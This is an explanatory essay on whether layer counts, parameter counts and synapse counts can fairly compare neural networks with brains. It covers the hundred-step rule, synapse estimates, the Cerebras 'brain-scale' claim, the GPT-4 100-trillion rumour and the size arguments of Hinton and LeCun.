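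Brains also have many feedback connections, which run from later areas back to earlier ones and which a standard convolutional network lacks. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen catalogued 305 connections among 32 areas of the macaque cortex involved in vision, and most of them came in pairs running in opposite directions. Even the visual relay in the thalamus gets only about a tenth of its synapses from the eyes and about three times as many from the cortex.

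### How many steps fit into a glance?

One argument for the resemblance is based on speed and doesn't depend on anatomical detail. Neurons are so slow, compared with how quickly people respond, that the brain can't be using many steps in a row. In 1982 Feldman and Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, proposed that cognitive scientists model the mind with large networks of simple connected units instead of conventional serial programs. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues gave the timing in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron's basic operation takes a few milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per operation, half a second allows 100 steps, while the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions.

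This "hundred-step rule" limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence, but not how much work it does, since billions of cells can act during each step. Feldman (1986) concluded from the rule, in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, that the brain does not work like a conventional computer, in which a processor fetches items from a passive memory. A philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong objects that the count depends on what one calls a step, since clicking "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer, and that conventional programs need not run one step at a time. Both objections are fair, but the rule still excludes any theory in which the brain does these tasks by running a serial program of a million instructions that each take at least one spike.

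Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot put a tighter limit on the time vision takes in *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996). They showed people new photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. Electrodes on the scalp showed that brain activity on trials with and without animals began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. The fastest reliable hand responses in experiments of this kind came later, at about 260 milliseconds, according to *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity*, which also mentions eye movements towards the correct picture at 120 milliseconds.

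*The power of the feed-forward sweep*, a review by Rufin VanRullen, describes an experiment that tested whether the electrodes had only picked up physical differences between animal pictures and other pictures. People looked for animals in one block of trials and for vehicles in the next, so the same pictures were targets in one block and non-targets in the other. Some differences between the kinds of picture appeared earlier, but the difference between targets and non-targets again began at about 150 milliseconds.

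Thorpe, Delorme and VanRullen (2001), in *Spike-based strategies for rapid processing*, estimated that a signal passes through about ten neurons between the light-sensitive cells of the eye and the cells that respond to faces and other objects. In monkeys, the cells that respond to objects do so within 100 to 150 milliseconds, which leaves little more than 10 milliseconds per neuron. Cortical cells rarely fire more than 100 times a second, so each has time to fire once or not at all before the next has to respond.

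### Sutskever's ten layers

In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post on a blog in January 2015, Sutskever reasoned that a neuron fires at most 100 times a second, and so at most ten times in a tenth of a second. He predicted that a large network with ten layers could therefore do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, provided its weights were right. By his argument, even one person with an uncanny skill that takes a tenth of a second would be enough to show that a network could have it too. He added that the network would not need to be impossibly wide, because the brain isn't.

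| Source | Time for the task | Time per step | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | About 500 ms | A few ms | About 100 |
| Thorpe and colleagues | 100–150 ms | Little more than 10 ms | About 10 |
| Sutskever | 100 ms | 10 ms | 10 |

Thorpe and colleagues used the number of neurons on the route to work out how much time each one had, whereas Sutskever used the firing rate to work out the number of steps. Sutskever's method only works if a neuron's maximum firing rate also limits how fast a signal can pass along a chain of different neurons, and it doesn't. Thorpe and colleagues point out that cells in a bat's auditory cortex can respond 8 milliseconds after a sound, which leaves only a couple of milliseconds for each stage on the way. At 2 milliseconds per step, 50 steps would fit into a tenth of a second. Ten steps is a reasonable figure for recognising pictures,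 but not for "anything".

Sutskever's argument also treats one artificial unit as equivalent to one neuron. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* calls this dubious when discussing a 2024 talk in which he repeated the argument. Sutskever had raised the problem himself in 2015, writing that the conclusion was "not scientific fact" because real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones. *Overview* (Guerzhoy, 2016), from a course in Toronto, uses lecture slides credited to Sutskever that give the conclusion without that caveat.

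Treating each neuron in a chain as one network layer could give too few layers or too many. If each of ten neurons in a row required the seven layers that Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate one, the network would have 70 layers, though this is probably far more than vision needs. But a unit passes on a precise number at every step, while a neuron with only 10 milliseconds to act sends one spike or none. If neurons signal by their firing rates and spikes arrive at random, one spike in 10 milliseconds is compatible with any underlying rate from about 5 to 474 per second, at 90 per cent confidence. Thorpe and colleagues calculate that conveying a rate of 100 per second, give or take 10, would take 281 neurons. They suspect that the brain uses the order of the spikes instead. Ten neurons that fire once each can do so in more than 3.6 million orders, while counting how many of them fired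 gives only 11 possible values.

The measured time also leaves out earlier preparation. Someone waiting for a flashed photograph already knows the instructions, and a chess master who sees a good move at a glance has spent years learning to do so. A network would need all of that knowledge in its weights or its input before its ten steps began. Sutskever's argument is only that suitable weights exist. Engineers still have to find them, a problem he addressed separately by pointing out that the usual training method worked surprisingly well in practice.

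With those qualifications, it is a good argument for a limited claim. People recognise objects with a short chain of slow parts working in parallel, so the task doesn't inherently need a long chain of reasoning. The record of image recognition largely supports this. The 2012 network had eight layers with adjustable weights and got 16.4 per cent of pictures wrong in the ImageNet contest, even with five guesses at each. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got 5.1 per cent wrong when he tried the test, but he took about a minute per picture, so his score doesn't measure what people can do at a glance. The first networks to beat that score had more than 20 layers. In 2021, however, Ankit Goyal and colleagues trained a 12-layer network that put over 80 per cent of ImageNet pictures in the right category on its first guess. That is comparable with well-known networks of more than 100 layers, so the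 extra depth had made good performance easier to reach but wasn't essential.

### Why a brain has no definite number of layers

Thorpe and colleagues took the speed of recognition as strong evidence that the signal travels mostly one way, with no time for loops. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) disagreed in *Time for retrieval in recurrent associative memories*. Earlier models had updated all their cells together in fixed cycles, so each trip around a loop took a whole cycle. Treves and colleagues analysed a network of simplified spiking cells in continuous time and found that feedback between cells could affect the result almost immediately. The network settled within tens of milliseconds, at a speed that depended mainly on how long the currents at its synapses lasted. The model shows that loops could be fast enough, but it doesn't show that the brain uses them this way.

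In 2019, Kohitij Kar and colleagues reported more direct evidence of feedback. The objects in some pictures were easy for monkeys to recognize but hard for a one-way network. Signals identifying the object appeared in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for others, as one would expect if recognizing these objects relied more on feedback.

Once a circuit has loops, its number of layers depends on how long it runs. Take one unit that receives a constant input of 1 and adds half of its own previous output:

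hₜ = 1 + 0.5 × hₜ₋₁

Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 at each step and adds half its own previous output. Starting from zero, its output is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. A chain of three units gives the same results if each receives the input of 1 and adds half the output of the unit before it. Engineers call this "unrolling" the loop. It turns one recurrent layer that runs for three steps into three ordinary layers with identical weights. In 2016, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio pointed out that some very deep image networks are equivalent to an unrolled shallow recurrent network if their layers share the same weights. They suggested that the visual cortex might likewise get the benefits of depth by reusing a few areas.

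The same few visual areas could therefore count as a shallow network after 100 milliseconds and a much deeper one after a second. Even then, the layer count would be approximate, because neurons don't update one layer at a time in step with a clock. Claims that the brain has only six or only ten layers are both wrong about how deep its processing can go.

Language models also have a loop, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, and the calculation starts again at the first layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can carry out up to 9,600 layers of calculation in sequence while writing 100 tokens. At 10 milliseconds per step, a person who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for hundreds of thousands of steps, so Sutskever's ten-layer argument does not apply to such thinking.

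## Can a model's parameters be counted against the brain's synapses?

Parameters and synapses have more in common than units and neurons do, or than a model's layers and the brain's do. Our World in Data (2026) explains that a model's parameters are mostly the weights on connections between units. Training adjusts these weights, as experience adjusts the strengths of synapses, where the brain probably stores most of what it learns. Both also greatly outnumber the units or neurons they connect. GPT-3 has about 37,000 parameters for each of its 4.7 million units, and a typical cortical neuron has thousands of synapses.

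Comparing the number of parameters in a model with the number of synapses in a brain is a reasonable place to start. If both store what they learn in adjustable connections, the number of connections should put some limit on how much they can learn, whatever the connections are made of.

### Parameters are not neurons

Many people compare parameters with neurons rather than synapses. *Parameters Are Not Neurons* (Khan, 2025) describes a popular online image that sets a language model's parameters beside the brain's 86 billion neurons. An explainer on the website Technically calls parameters "little neurons" but a few lines later describes synapses as the biological equivalent of parameters.

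GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are twice the number of neurons in a human brain, which makes the model look like two brains. This comparison is the most striking, but it is meaningless because it compares connections with cells. Comparing the model's units with neurons instead makes it about 1/18,000 of a brain.

### GPT-3 as a fraction of a brain

Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI debuts massive GPT-3 AI upgrade with over 175 billion parameters* (2020) said GPT-3 had 175 billion "synapses" and the brain nearly 100 trillion, so there was "a long way to go before the two are on parity". In the video *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, the podcaster Lex Fridman put the number of synapses in the brain at 100 trillion or more, possibly 1,000 trillion. By his figures, GPT-3 could have 1/570 as many parameters as the brain has synapses, or only 1/5,700.

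*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives the most direct count. The researchers counted synapses under an electron microscope in small blocks of cortex from five young men, then multiplied the density by the volume of the cortex. The average was 164 trillion synapses. Human tissue often arrives a day or two after death, so they also tested the effect of delay on brains from a dog, a cow and three pigs. A two-day delay lowered the density by only about 4 per cent. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a total of about 150 trillion.

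Most other figures come from multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron, and that average is often poorly sourced. AI Impacts noticed that Wikipedia had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses to get 700 trillion. The 7,000 applied only to the neocortex, which has 20 billion neurons according to Wikipedia's source, so the product should have been 140 trillion. Most of the brain's other neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few synapses each. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, lists 360 trillion based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but notes that this number does not appear in the work cited for it.

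*On human nanoscale synaptome*, a 2024 paper, collects estimates of 30 to 138 billion neurons with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses each. It halves the product to avoid counting each synapse twice, once for each cell it joins. Halving is correct only if "synapses per neuron" includes both a cell's incoming and outgoing connections, which popular accounts rarely specify. The halved totals range from 15 trillion to about 2,000 trillion synapses.

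Synapse density gives a rough check on these totals. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, and *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) reports about 1.1 billion in one layer of the adult frontal cortex. The human cortex has roughly half a litre of grey matter, so these densities would give 330 and 550 trillion synapses. The direct counts may be too low by a factor of two or three, or the densities may be too high for the cortex as a whole.

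| Synapses | Basis | GPT-3's parameters as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trillion | 16 billion cortical neurons with 1,000 synapses each | 1/90 |
| 140 trillion | 20 billion cortical neurons with 7,000 each | 1/800 |
| 164 trillion | Direct count, neocortex | 1/940 |
| 180–320 trillion | AI Impacts, whole brain | 1/1,000 to 1/1,800 |
| 360 trillion | BioNumbers, cortex | 1/2,100 |
| 1,000 trillion | Top of the textbook range | 1/5,700 |

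The figure in the last row may not describe an adult brain. AI Impacts found 1,000 trillion synapses quoted for a three-year-old and 100 to 500 trillion for adults.

Measuring in honeybees makes the same model sound different again. If a honeybee's forebrain has about a billion synapses, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters equal 175 bees, or about one hedgehog, and a human neocortex equals 140,000 bees. The ratio of GPT-3 to the neocortex is still 1/800. The billion synapses per bee is itself a guess, based on the human figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron.

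### Which part of the brain counts?

GPT-3 processes text, while a large share of the brain's synapses serve other jobs, such as seeing, walking and regulating the heartbeat. The classical language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, take up perhaps 6 per cent of the cortex. On the lowest count in the table, they would have about a trillion synapses. GPT-3's parameters equal 1/90 of the synapses in the whole cortex on that count, but would equal nearly a fifth of those in the language areas.

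The assumption that one parameter equals about one synapse fails badly for vision and hearing, even though GPT-3's passable prose might seem to support it. Vision takes up perhaps 30 per cent of the cortex, which would be about 5 trillion synapses, but networks with around 100 million parameters classify photographs very well. Hearing takes up about 7 per cent, or a trillion synapses, but OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper comes close to human accuracy on much English speech with about 1.5 billion parameters.

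The visual cortex also tracks movement, judges distance and helps guide the hands, so a photo classifier does only a small part of its work. The language areas may also do more than GPT-3 does. Without a brain region that does exactly the same job as a network, nobody can use these ratios to work out how many synapses are equivalent to one parameter.

### Shared weights and idle weights

A convolutional network reuses its weights across a picture, while a brain needs separate synapses for each position. The first layer of the image network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest has about 35,000 weights and applies them at 3,025 positions in each picture. With separate weights at every position, that layer would need 105 million.

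Transformers reuse their weights across tokens. GPT-3 can take in 2,048 tokens at once and applies nearly all of its 175 billion weights to each of them. Counting every use as a connection gives about 360 trillion connections, which is more than most estimates of the brain's synapses. For comparing memory, 175 billion is the right number, because copies of a weight can't differ and so store nothing extra. But someone could defend using 360 trillion to compare wiring.

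Many recent models leave most of their weights idle at any moment. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks of weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It is nearly four times the size of GPT-3 if all its parameters are counted, but only about a fifth of the size if the count includes just those used for each token.

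*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared the two ways of counting by asking models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, and the number in use explained 41 per cent. The total is probably also the fairer figure to compare with the brain, where cells fire so rarely that most synapses are idle at any given moment.

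Unlike a finished model's weights, synapses change during use, sometimes within a single burst of spikes. Over longer periods, whole synapses form and disappear. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, which are tiny knobs on the dendrites. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) reports that small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. Describing one synapse properly may therefore take several numbers. Language models also temporarily store intermediate results for earlier tokens as they work, but the parameter count doesn't include them.

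### How many bits does each one hold?

Measuring how many bits of information a synapse and a parameter can each store might give a conversion rate between them. One bit can represent two possibilities, and each additional bit doubles that number.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment in the rat hippocampus, where an axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and belong to the same cell, so if experience sets their strength, the two should be equally strong. The team measured each synapse's strength by the size of its spine, because the two are closely related.

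In 17 such pairs, the two spines were nearly identical, with a typical variation of about 8 per cent in volume. Across all spines, volume varied by a factor of 60. From the 8 per cent variation, the team calculated that sizes about 17 per cent apart could be distinguished reliably enough. Since 1.17 multiplied by itself 26 times is about 60, the range contains 26 distinguishable sizes, which take 4.7 bits to represent.

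Seventeen pairs from three rats are a small sample for a figure about brains in general. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the main dataset with a different method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Karbowski and Urban used spine volumes and surface areas from several mammals, including humans, and found only about 2 to 3 bits.

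*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's parameters can store by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. For example, recording a token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, one more bit is enough to identify it, so the model must have stored the other ten. The team trained models on more and more strings until the total stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

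Other tests give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of about 2 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a finished model.

The estimates of roughly 2 to 5 bits per synapse and 1 to 4 bits per parameter are not equivalent, because they measure different things. Bartol and colleagues estimated how many states of one synapse could be distinguished under an electron microscope. Morris and colleagues measured how much information a whole network could reproduce through its output. Counting the possible states of a 16-bit parameter would give 16 bits, but the networks reproduced less than a quarter of that per parameter.

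A brain may also lose much of the information its synapses could hold. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that an ideal observer could read every synapse directly, whereas a brain has to retrieve what it knows through the activity of its cells. Synapses are also unreliable, and many spikes release no neurotransmitter. For a synapse that responds to half of its spikes, Bartol and colleagues calculated that reducing the noise to 8 per cent by averaging takes 145 spikes, or nearly two and a half minutes at one spike per second. In the networks with few synapses that *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses, giving each synapse more levels of strength hardly changes how much information it stores.

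The 4.7-bit figure, however, leaves out any information stored in which cells connect to which, and brains can change those connections. Nobody has measured how much information a living brain can retrieve per synapse. The preprint *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) described the field as lacking a framework for quantifying what a network's connections store, and proposed one for a simple kind of memory network.

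### Do more connections mean more ability?

Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues examined 107 macaque and 81 mouse neurons from the primary visual cortex and found that the mouse neurons received two to five times more synapses. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses*, Wildenberg said that people, including neuroscientists, tend to assume that more connections make an animal smarter. The result is evidence against ranking species by synapses per neuron. It is weaker evidence against ranking them by total synapses, because a macaque has so many more neurons that it still has more synapses overall.

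The pattern also reverses in part of the macaque's prefrontal cortex, which is important for working memory. Cells there have more spines than the mouse cells do, according to the review *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*. A three-year-old also has more synapses than an adult, if the figures for children are even roughly right, but can do far less.

A smaller AI model can outperform a larger one if it is trained on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used about as much computation to train it as DeepMind had used for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored over 67 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60 per cent. Chinchilla also did better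 than GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

Since then, much smaller models have overtaken GPT-3. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, has 4 billion parameters, about a 44th as many as GPT-3. Its base version scores about 73 per cent on MMLU, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-3. Some of the gain may come from test questions that leaked into its training data, but leaks are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

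Li argues that parameter count is still a good predictor of how many obscure facts a model can recall. Better training can fit reasoning and the ability to follow instructions into fewer parameters, but a model can't deduce the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store it. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores on the factual questions. Li found no sign that newer models did better than older ones of the same size. Even so, a model's score gives its size only to within a factor of about three.

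### What a rough count can support

By the direct count, the neocortex has about 100 times as many synapses as the largest model in that sample has parameters. The lowest synapse count in the table gives a ratio of 10 and the highest gives one of over 600, so the brain has more adjustable connections than any of these models on every count.

The brain probably also has more storage than the model, though this is less certain. Suppose the brain has a hundred times as many synapses as the model has parameters. If a working brain could retrieve only a tenth of a bit per synapse, and the model stores 3.6 bits per parameter, the brain would have only about three times as much usable storage.

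These gaps don't measure how far AI is from human ability. Nothing special happens when a model reaches 100 trillion parameters, the size that a false rumour attributed to GPT-4. The brain's synapse count isn't a minimum requirement either, since Qwen3-4B can answer questions in dozens of academic subjects with fewer parameters than a hedgehog has synapses.

A rough count is more useful for judging whether computers could hold a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses. At two bytes each, 164 trillion parameters would take up 328 terabytes, about the combined memory of 4,100 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes each. The largest AI data centres have many times that number of chips, so they could hold such a network even if the synapse count is several times too low. Training it would be much harder, because at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter it would need about 3,300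 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a recent Meta model that was trained on 15 trillion.

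## What happened when parameter counts were presented to the public as brain size?

In August 2021 Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of very large computer chips, announced what it called the world's first "brain-scale" AI system. Cerebras put the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses and the largest AI systems of the day at about a trillion "synapse equivalents, called parameters", or 1 per cent of a brain. One of its new computers, the size of a dorm-room refrigerator, could support a model with 120 trillion parameters.

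Calling parameters "synapse equivalents" presents an assumed conversion rate as a definition. Nobody knows how many parameters correspond to one synapse, but a reader of the press release would not have guessed that the question was open.

Cerebras also had no brain-sized network. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Will Knight of Wired that engineers had tried out the system with "synthetic parameters", presumably placeholder numbers, and that "there is no model yet" of that size (*A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, 2021). Only the computer's memory had reached the scale of a brain. It held up to 2.4 petabytes, or 20 bytes for each of 120 trillion parameters, because training has to store several numbers for every weight.

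In 2021 there was some reason to expect such models soon. Feldman told VentureBeat that Google had increased the number of parameters about 1,000 times in two years, and Google's largest model had reached 1.6 trillion parameters that January. At the same pace, another hundredfold increase would have taken 16 months. VentureBeat stated without qualification that more parameters make a model more sophisticated, a common view at the time that the Chinchilla results undermined in 2022.

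LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, use "glosslighting" for a habit they see throughout the AI field. People give a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, benefit from its everyday associations, and retreat to the technical meaning when someone objects. The paper's examples include "hallucination" and "reasoning", and "brain-scale" fits well too. Its technical meaning is that a computer has room for as many parameters as a brain has synapses, which was true of the Cerebras machine on the usual synapse count. A casual reader could easily think it means that the machine matches a brain. LaCroix and colleagues add that glosslighting does not require an intent to deceive, because the misunderstanding is foreseeable either way.

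### From "will be about" to "has"

Feldman also told Knight that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood that its next language model, GPT-4, would have about 100 trillion parameters. He had a commercial interest in such models because, according to an analyst who spoke to Knight, the Cerebras system made sense only for training the very largest ones.

In September 2021 Alberto Romero, who writes about AI for general readers, published an article based on Feldman's remark, thinking he had found a scoop. He described what happened in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, an essay that is partly an apology. He had quoted the remark word for word, but he left "about" out of the headline and changed "several years" to "a few years" in his own text. By the time the figure went viral, the tense of the claim had also changed.

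| Date | Who | Size of GPT-4 | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Feldman, in Wired | "will be about 100 trillion parameters" | Not "for several years" |
| September 2021 | Romero | "Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters" | "in a few years" |
| January 2023 | Simon Høiberg, on Twitter | "has 100 trillion parameters" | "soon" |

Romero now thinks that both details he left out should have made him more careful. Feldman said "about" because OpenAI had not yet built the model, so its size was not fixed. "Several years" hardly fits a model that people expected in 2023, so Feldman might have been talking about a later system, even though he called it GPT-4.

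Romero's article drew about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure at an online meetup soon afterwards. He asked the audience not to repeat what he said, but some of them did. Romero waited until April 2022 to publish a correction, which eventually drew about 200,000 views, and later put a notice at the top of the old article.

The figure might have stopped spreading if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. Millions of people then wanted to know about GPT-4, and charts that set a tiny GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 began to circulate. Two of them had about 5 million views combined on Twitter, 25 times as many as Romero's correction. One person who shared a chart called it "a frightening visual". Høiberg, whose tweet appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, was delighted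 and predicted that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy". Romero had assumed that people would trace the figure back to his article and find the notice, but few did. One reader replied to his essay, admitted to spreading the figure too, and went back to correct three posts.

In January 2023 an interviewer asked Altman about the claim, and Futurism reported that he called it "complete bullshit". Altman also said he didn't know where the rumours came from. This rumour came from the head of a company Altman had invested in, in an article that also quoted Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the chart. Futurism called the charts "completely made up", which wasn't quite right, because the figure came from a named source in a major magazine. The people who made the charts had left out both the source and the caveats.

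OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. A later rumour, repeated in Observer's *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), was that it consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. If the rumour is right, the viral figure was nearly 60 times too high.

The charts compared GPT-4 only with GPT-3. But the 100 trillion parameters they gave for GPT-4 matched the number of synapses that Cerebras and many others gave for the brain, so anyone who knew that number could conclude that OpenAI was about to release an artificial brain. People alarmed for that reason had to assume that a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be as capable as a brain. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had hinted as early as September 2021 that GPT-4 might improve on GPT-3 through efficiency and better data rather than size.

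### The 2027 document

A similar figure appeared again in 2024, in an anonymous document that circulated as a leak from OpenAI. Geeky Gadgets called the document speculative and "not entirely verifiable", but described its contents at length. The author claimed that OpenAI had trained a 125-trillion-parameter model called Q-Star and had held it back because it cost too much to run or release. The author also compared parameters with the brain's synapses, discussed how performance improves as the count rises, and expected human-level AI by 2027.

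A synapse count implies a date only if one assumes that human-level ability arrives when a model reaches that size, and that somebody will build such a model by then. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2027, the argument will have been a bad one unless the size of the models was the reason. The story about Q-Star is also hard to believe, because at Chinchilla's ratio of training text to parameters, it would have needed more than 160 times as much text as Meta's 15-trillion-token model.

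Geeky Gadgets then made the common mistake of confusing parameters with neurons, explaining that parameters "are like the brain cells of AI". If each parameter counted as a neuron, 125 trillion of them would match the neuron count of about 1,450 human brains.

### Hinton: fewer connections, more knowledge

Some experts also argued from connection counts. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. That May, he cited a size comparison as one reason he had changed his mind. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with Hinton's figure of between 500 billion and a trillion for the technology behind ChatGPT. Hinton said that GPT-4 nevertheless knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so perhaps it had a "much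 better learning algorithm" than people do.

He made the argument to a much larger audience that October on the television programme *60 Minutes*. The transcript is in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). His reasoning has four steps:

1. The biggest chatbots have about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.
2. They know far more than any one person does.
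3. So they hold more knowledge per connection.
4. This suggests that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

The first step is fair as a rough count, but it compares the whole brain with a program that works mainly with text. If only a few trillion synapses store the kind of knowledge a chatbot has, most of the hundredfold gap disappears. The second step is true of facts that people have written down, but a person also knows hundreds of faces, the way home and how to tie a shoelace, and a quiz would measure none of this.

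The more serious problem is in the last step, where Hinton left out how much the chatbot had read. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checks LeCun's figures and confirms that large language models are typically trained on about 10¹³ tokens. LeCun equated this with 170,000 years of reading. At four tokens to every three words, 10¹³ tokens are 7.5 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day reads about 44 million words a year, and would need about 170,000 years to finish.

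Even if a very dedicated person keeps this up for 50 years, the model has read 3,400 times as much. If "hundreds of times more" knowledge means 300 times, the model has 30,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the person, but only about a tenth as much per word read. Nobody can really measure knowledge this way, and people learn from much besides reading. Still, Hinton's own figures make the machine look like a better or worse learner than a person, depending on whether one divides by connections or by words read.

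DeepMind trained Chinchilla and Gopher by nearly the same method. The main difference was that Chinchilla was trained on more text, and it scored higher than Gopher despite being smaller. Hinton's reasoning would imply that Chinchilla had a better way of getting knowledge into its connections, but a small network may hold a lot of knowledge simply because it was trained on a lot of examples.

In May 2023, Hinton answered the complaint that machines need too much data by saying that a model like GPT-4, once trained, can learn new things very quickly, much as a physicist takes in a new experimental result faster than a school pupil would. This is a good point about what trained models can do, but it doesn't support the argument from connection counts. A model that learns a task from a few examples in its input normally does so without changing any of its parameters, which means the new knowledge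 isn't stored in its connections.

Hinton was careful to say "suggests" and "may be", and his conclusion could still be right. The usual training method might well pack more knowledge into each connection than a brain can. He also had a stronger argument that doesn't depend on brain size, which is that copies of a model, unlike people, can share what they have learned almost instantly.

### LeCun: as many connections as a cat, and less sense

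Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, started with models of about the same size and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He had often said that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. At a conference in Dubai in February 2024, Observer reported, he added a calculation. A cat has about 800 million neurons, and at 2,000 synapses per neuron, that makes 1.6 trillion synapses, which LeCun called "the equivalent" of a language model's parameters. By that count, the largest language models had about as many connections as a cat. Yet he said a cat understands the physical world, plans complex actions and can do some reasoning, "much better than the biggest LLMs" (large language models). By this reasoning, the models lacked something other than size.

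The cat's total is plausible, though a bit lucky. Multiplying a later count of about 250 million neurons in a cat's cortex by the human figure of 7,000 synapses per cortical neuron gives 1.75 trillion synapses. The match also depends on the unconfirmed rumour about GPT-4's parameter count. GPT-3.5, which Observer put at 175 billion parameters, would have only a ninth of the cat's total.

LeCun's argument works quite well against one kind of opponent, someone who believes that a parameter does the same job as a synapse and that ability depends only on how many there are. That person would have to expect a model with 1.6 trillion parameters to do what a cat does. It can't, so at least one of the two beliefs is false, but the comparison doesn't show which. A synapse may do the job of many parameters, in which case the model is much smaller than a cat's brain. The model's design may be wrong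 for the task. Or the model may never have had the chance to learn, since a program trained on text has had no practice at physical tasks such as jumping.

LeCun favours a mixture of the last two explanations. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes JEPA, the alternative design he was promoting in 2025, which learns to predict what happens in the world. One version, V-JEPA 2, learned from a large collection of internet video and a small amount of robot data. Success with this approach would support his view, but would not show how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from the video.

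The result also depends on which abilities are compared. A cat can't summarise a contract or explain a joke in French. Hinton judged models by what they knew of the written record, while LeCun judged them by how they would cope with the physical world. This choice determines the result regardless of synapse counts, as applying each man's test to the other's animal shows.

| A model with about a trillion connections, compared with | Judged by written knowledge | Judged by handling the physical world |
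|---|---|---|
| A person, with 100 times as many | Does better with fewer, so it learns better (Hinton) | Does worse with fewer, so it may just be too small |
| A cat, with about as many | Does better with the same number, so it learns better | Does worse with the same number, so something is missing (LeCun) |

The machine learns better than either animal when tested on written knowledge, but worse than both when tested on the physical world. Its parameter count changes only how people excuse the worse result.

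LeCun also argued, Observer reported, that the widespread fear of powerful models was largely imaginary because the technology was nowhere near human level or even cat level. This doesn't follow, even if he was right about how the models of early 2024 compared with cats. On LeCun's account, a cat was smarter than any of those models, but a cat can't write a computer virus. The danger of a system depends on what it can do, and a system can be much worse than a cat at some tasks while being very good at others that matter more.

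### Too small to worry about, or too small to stop

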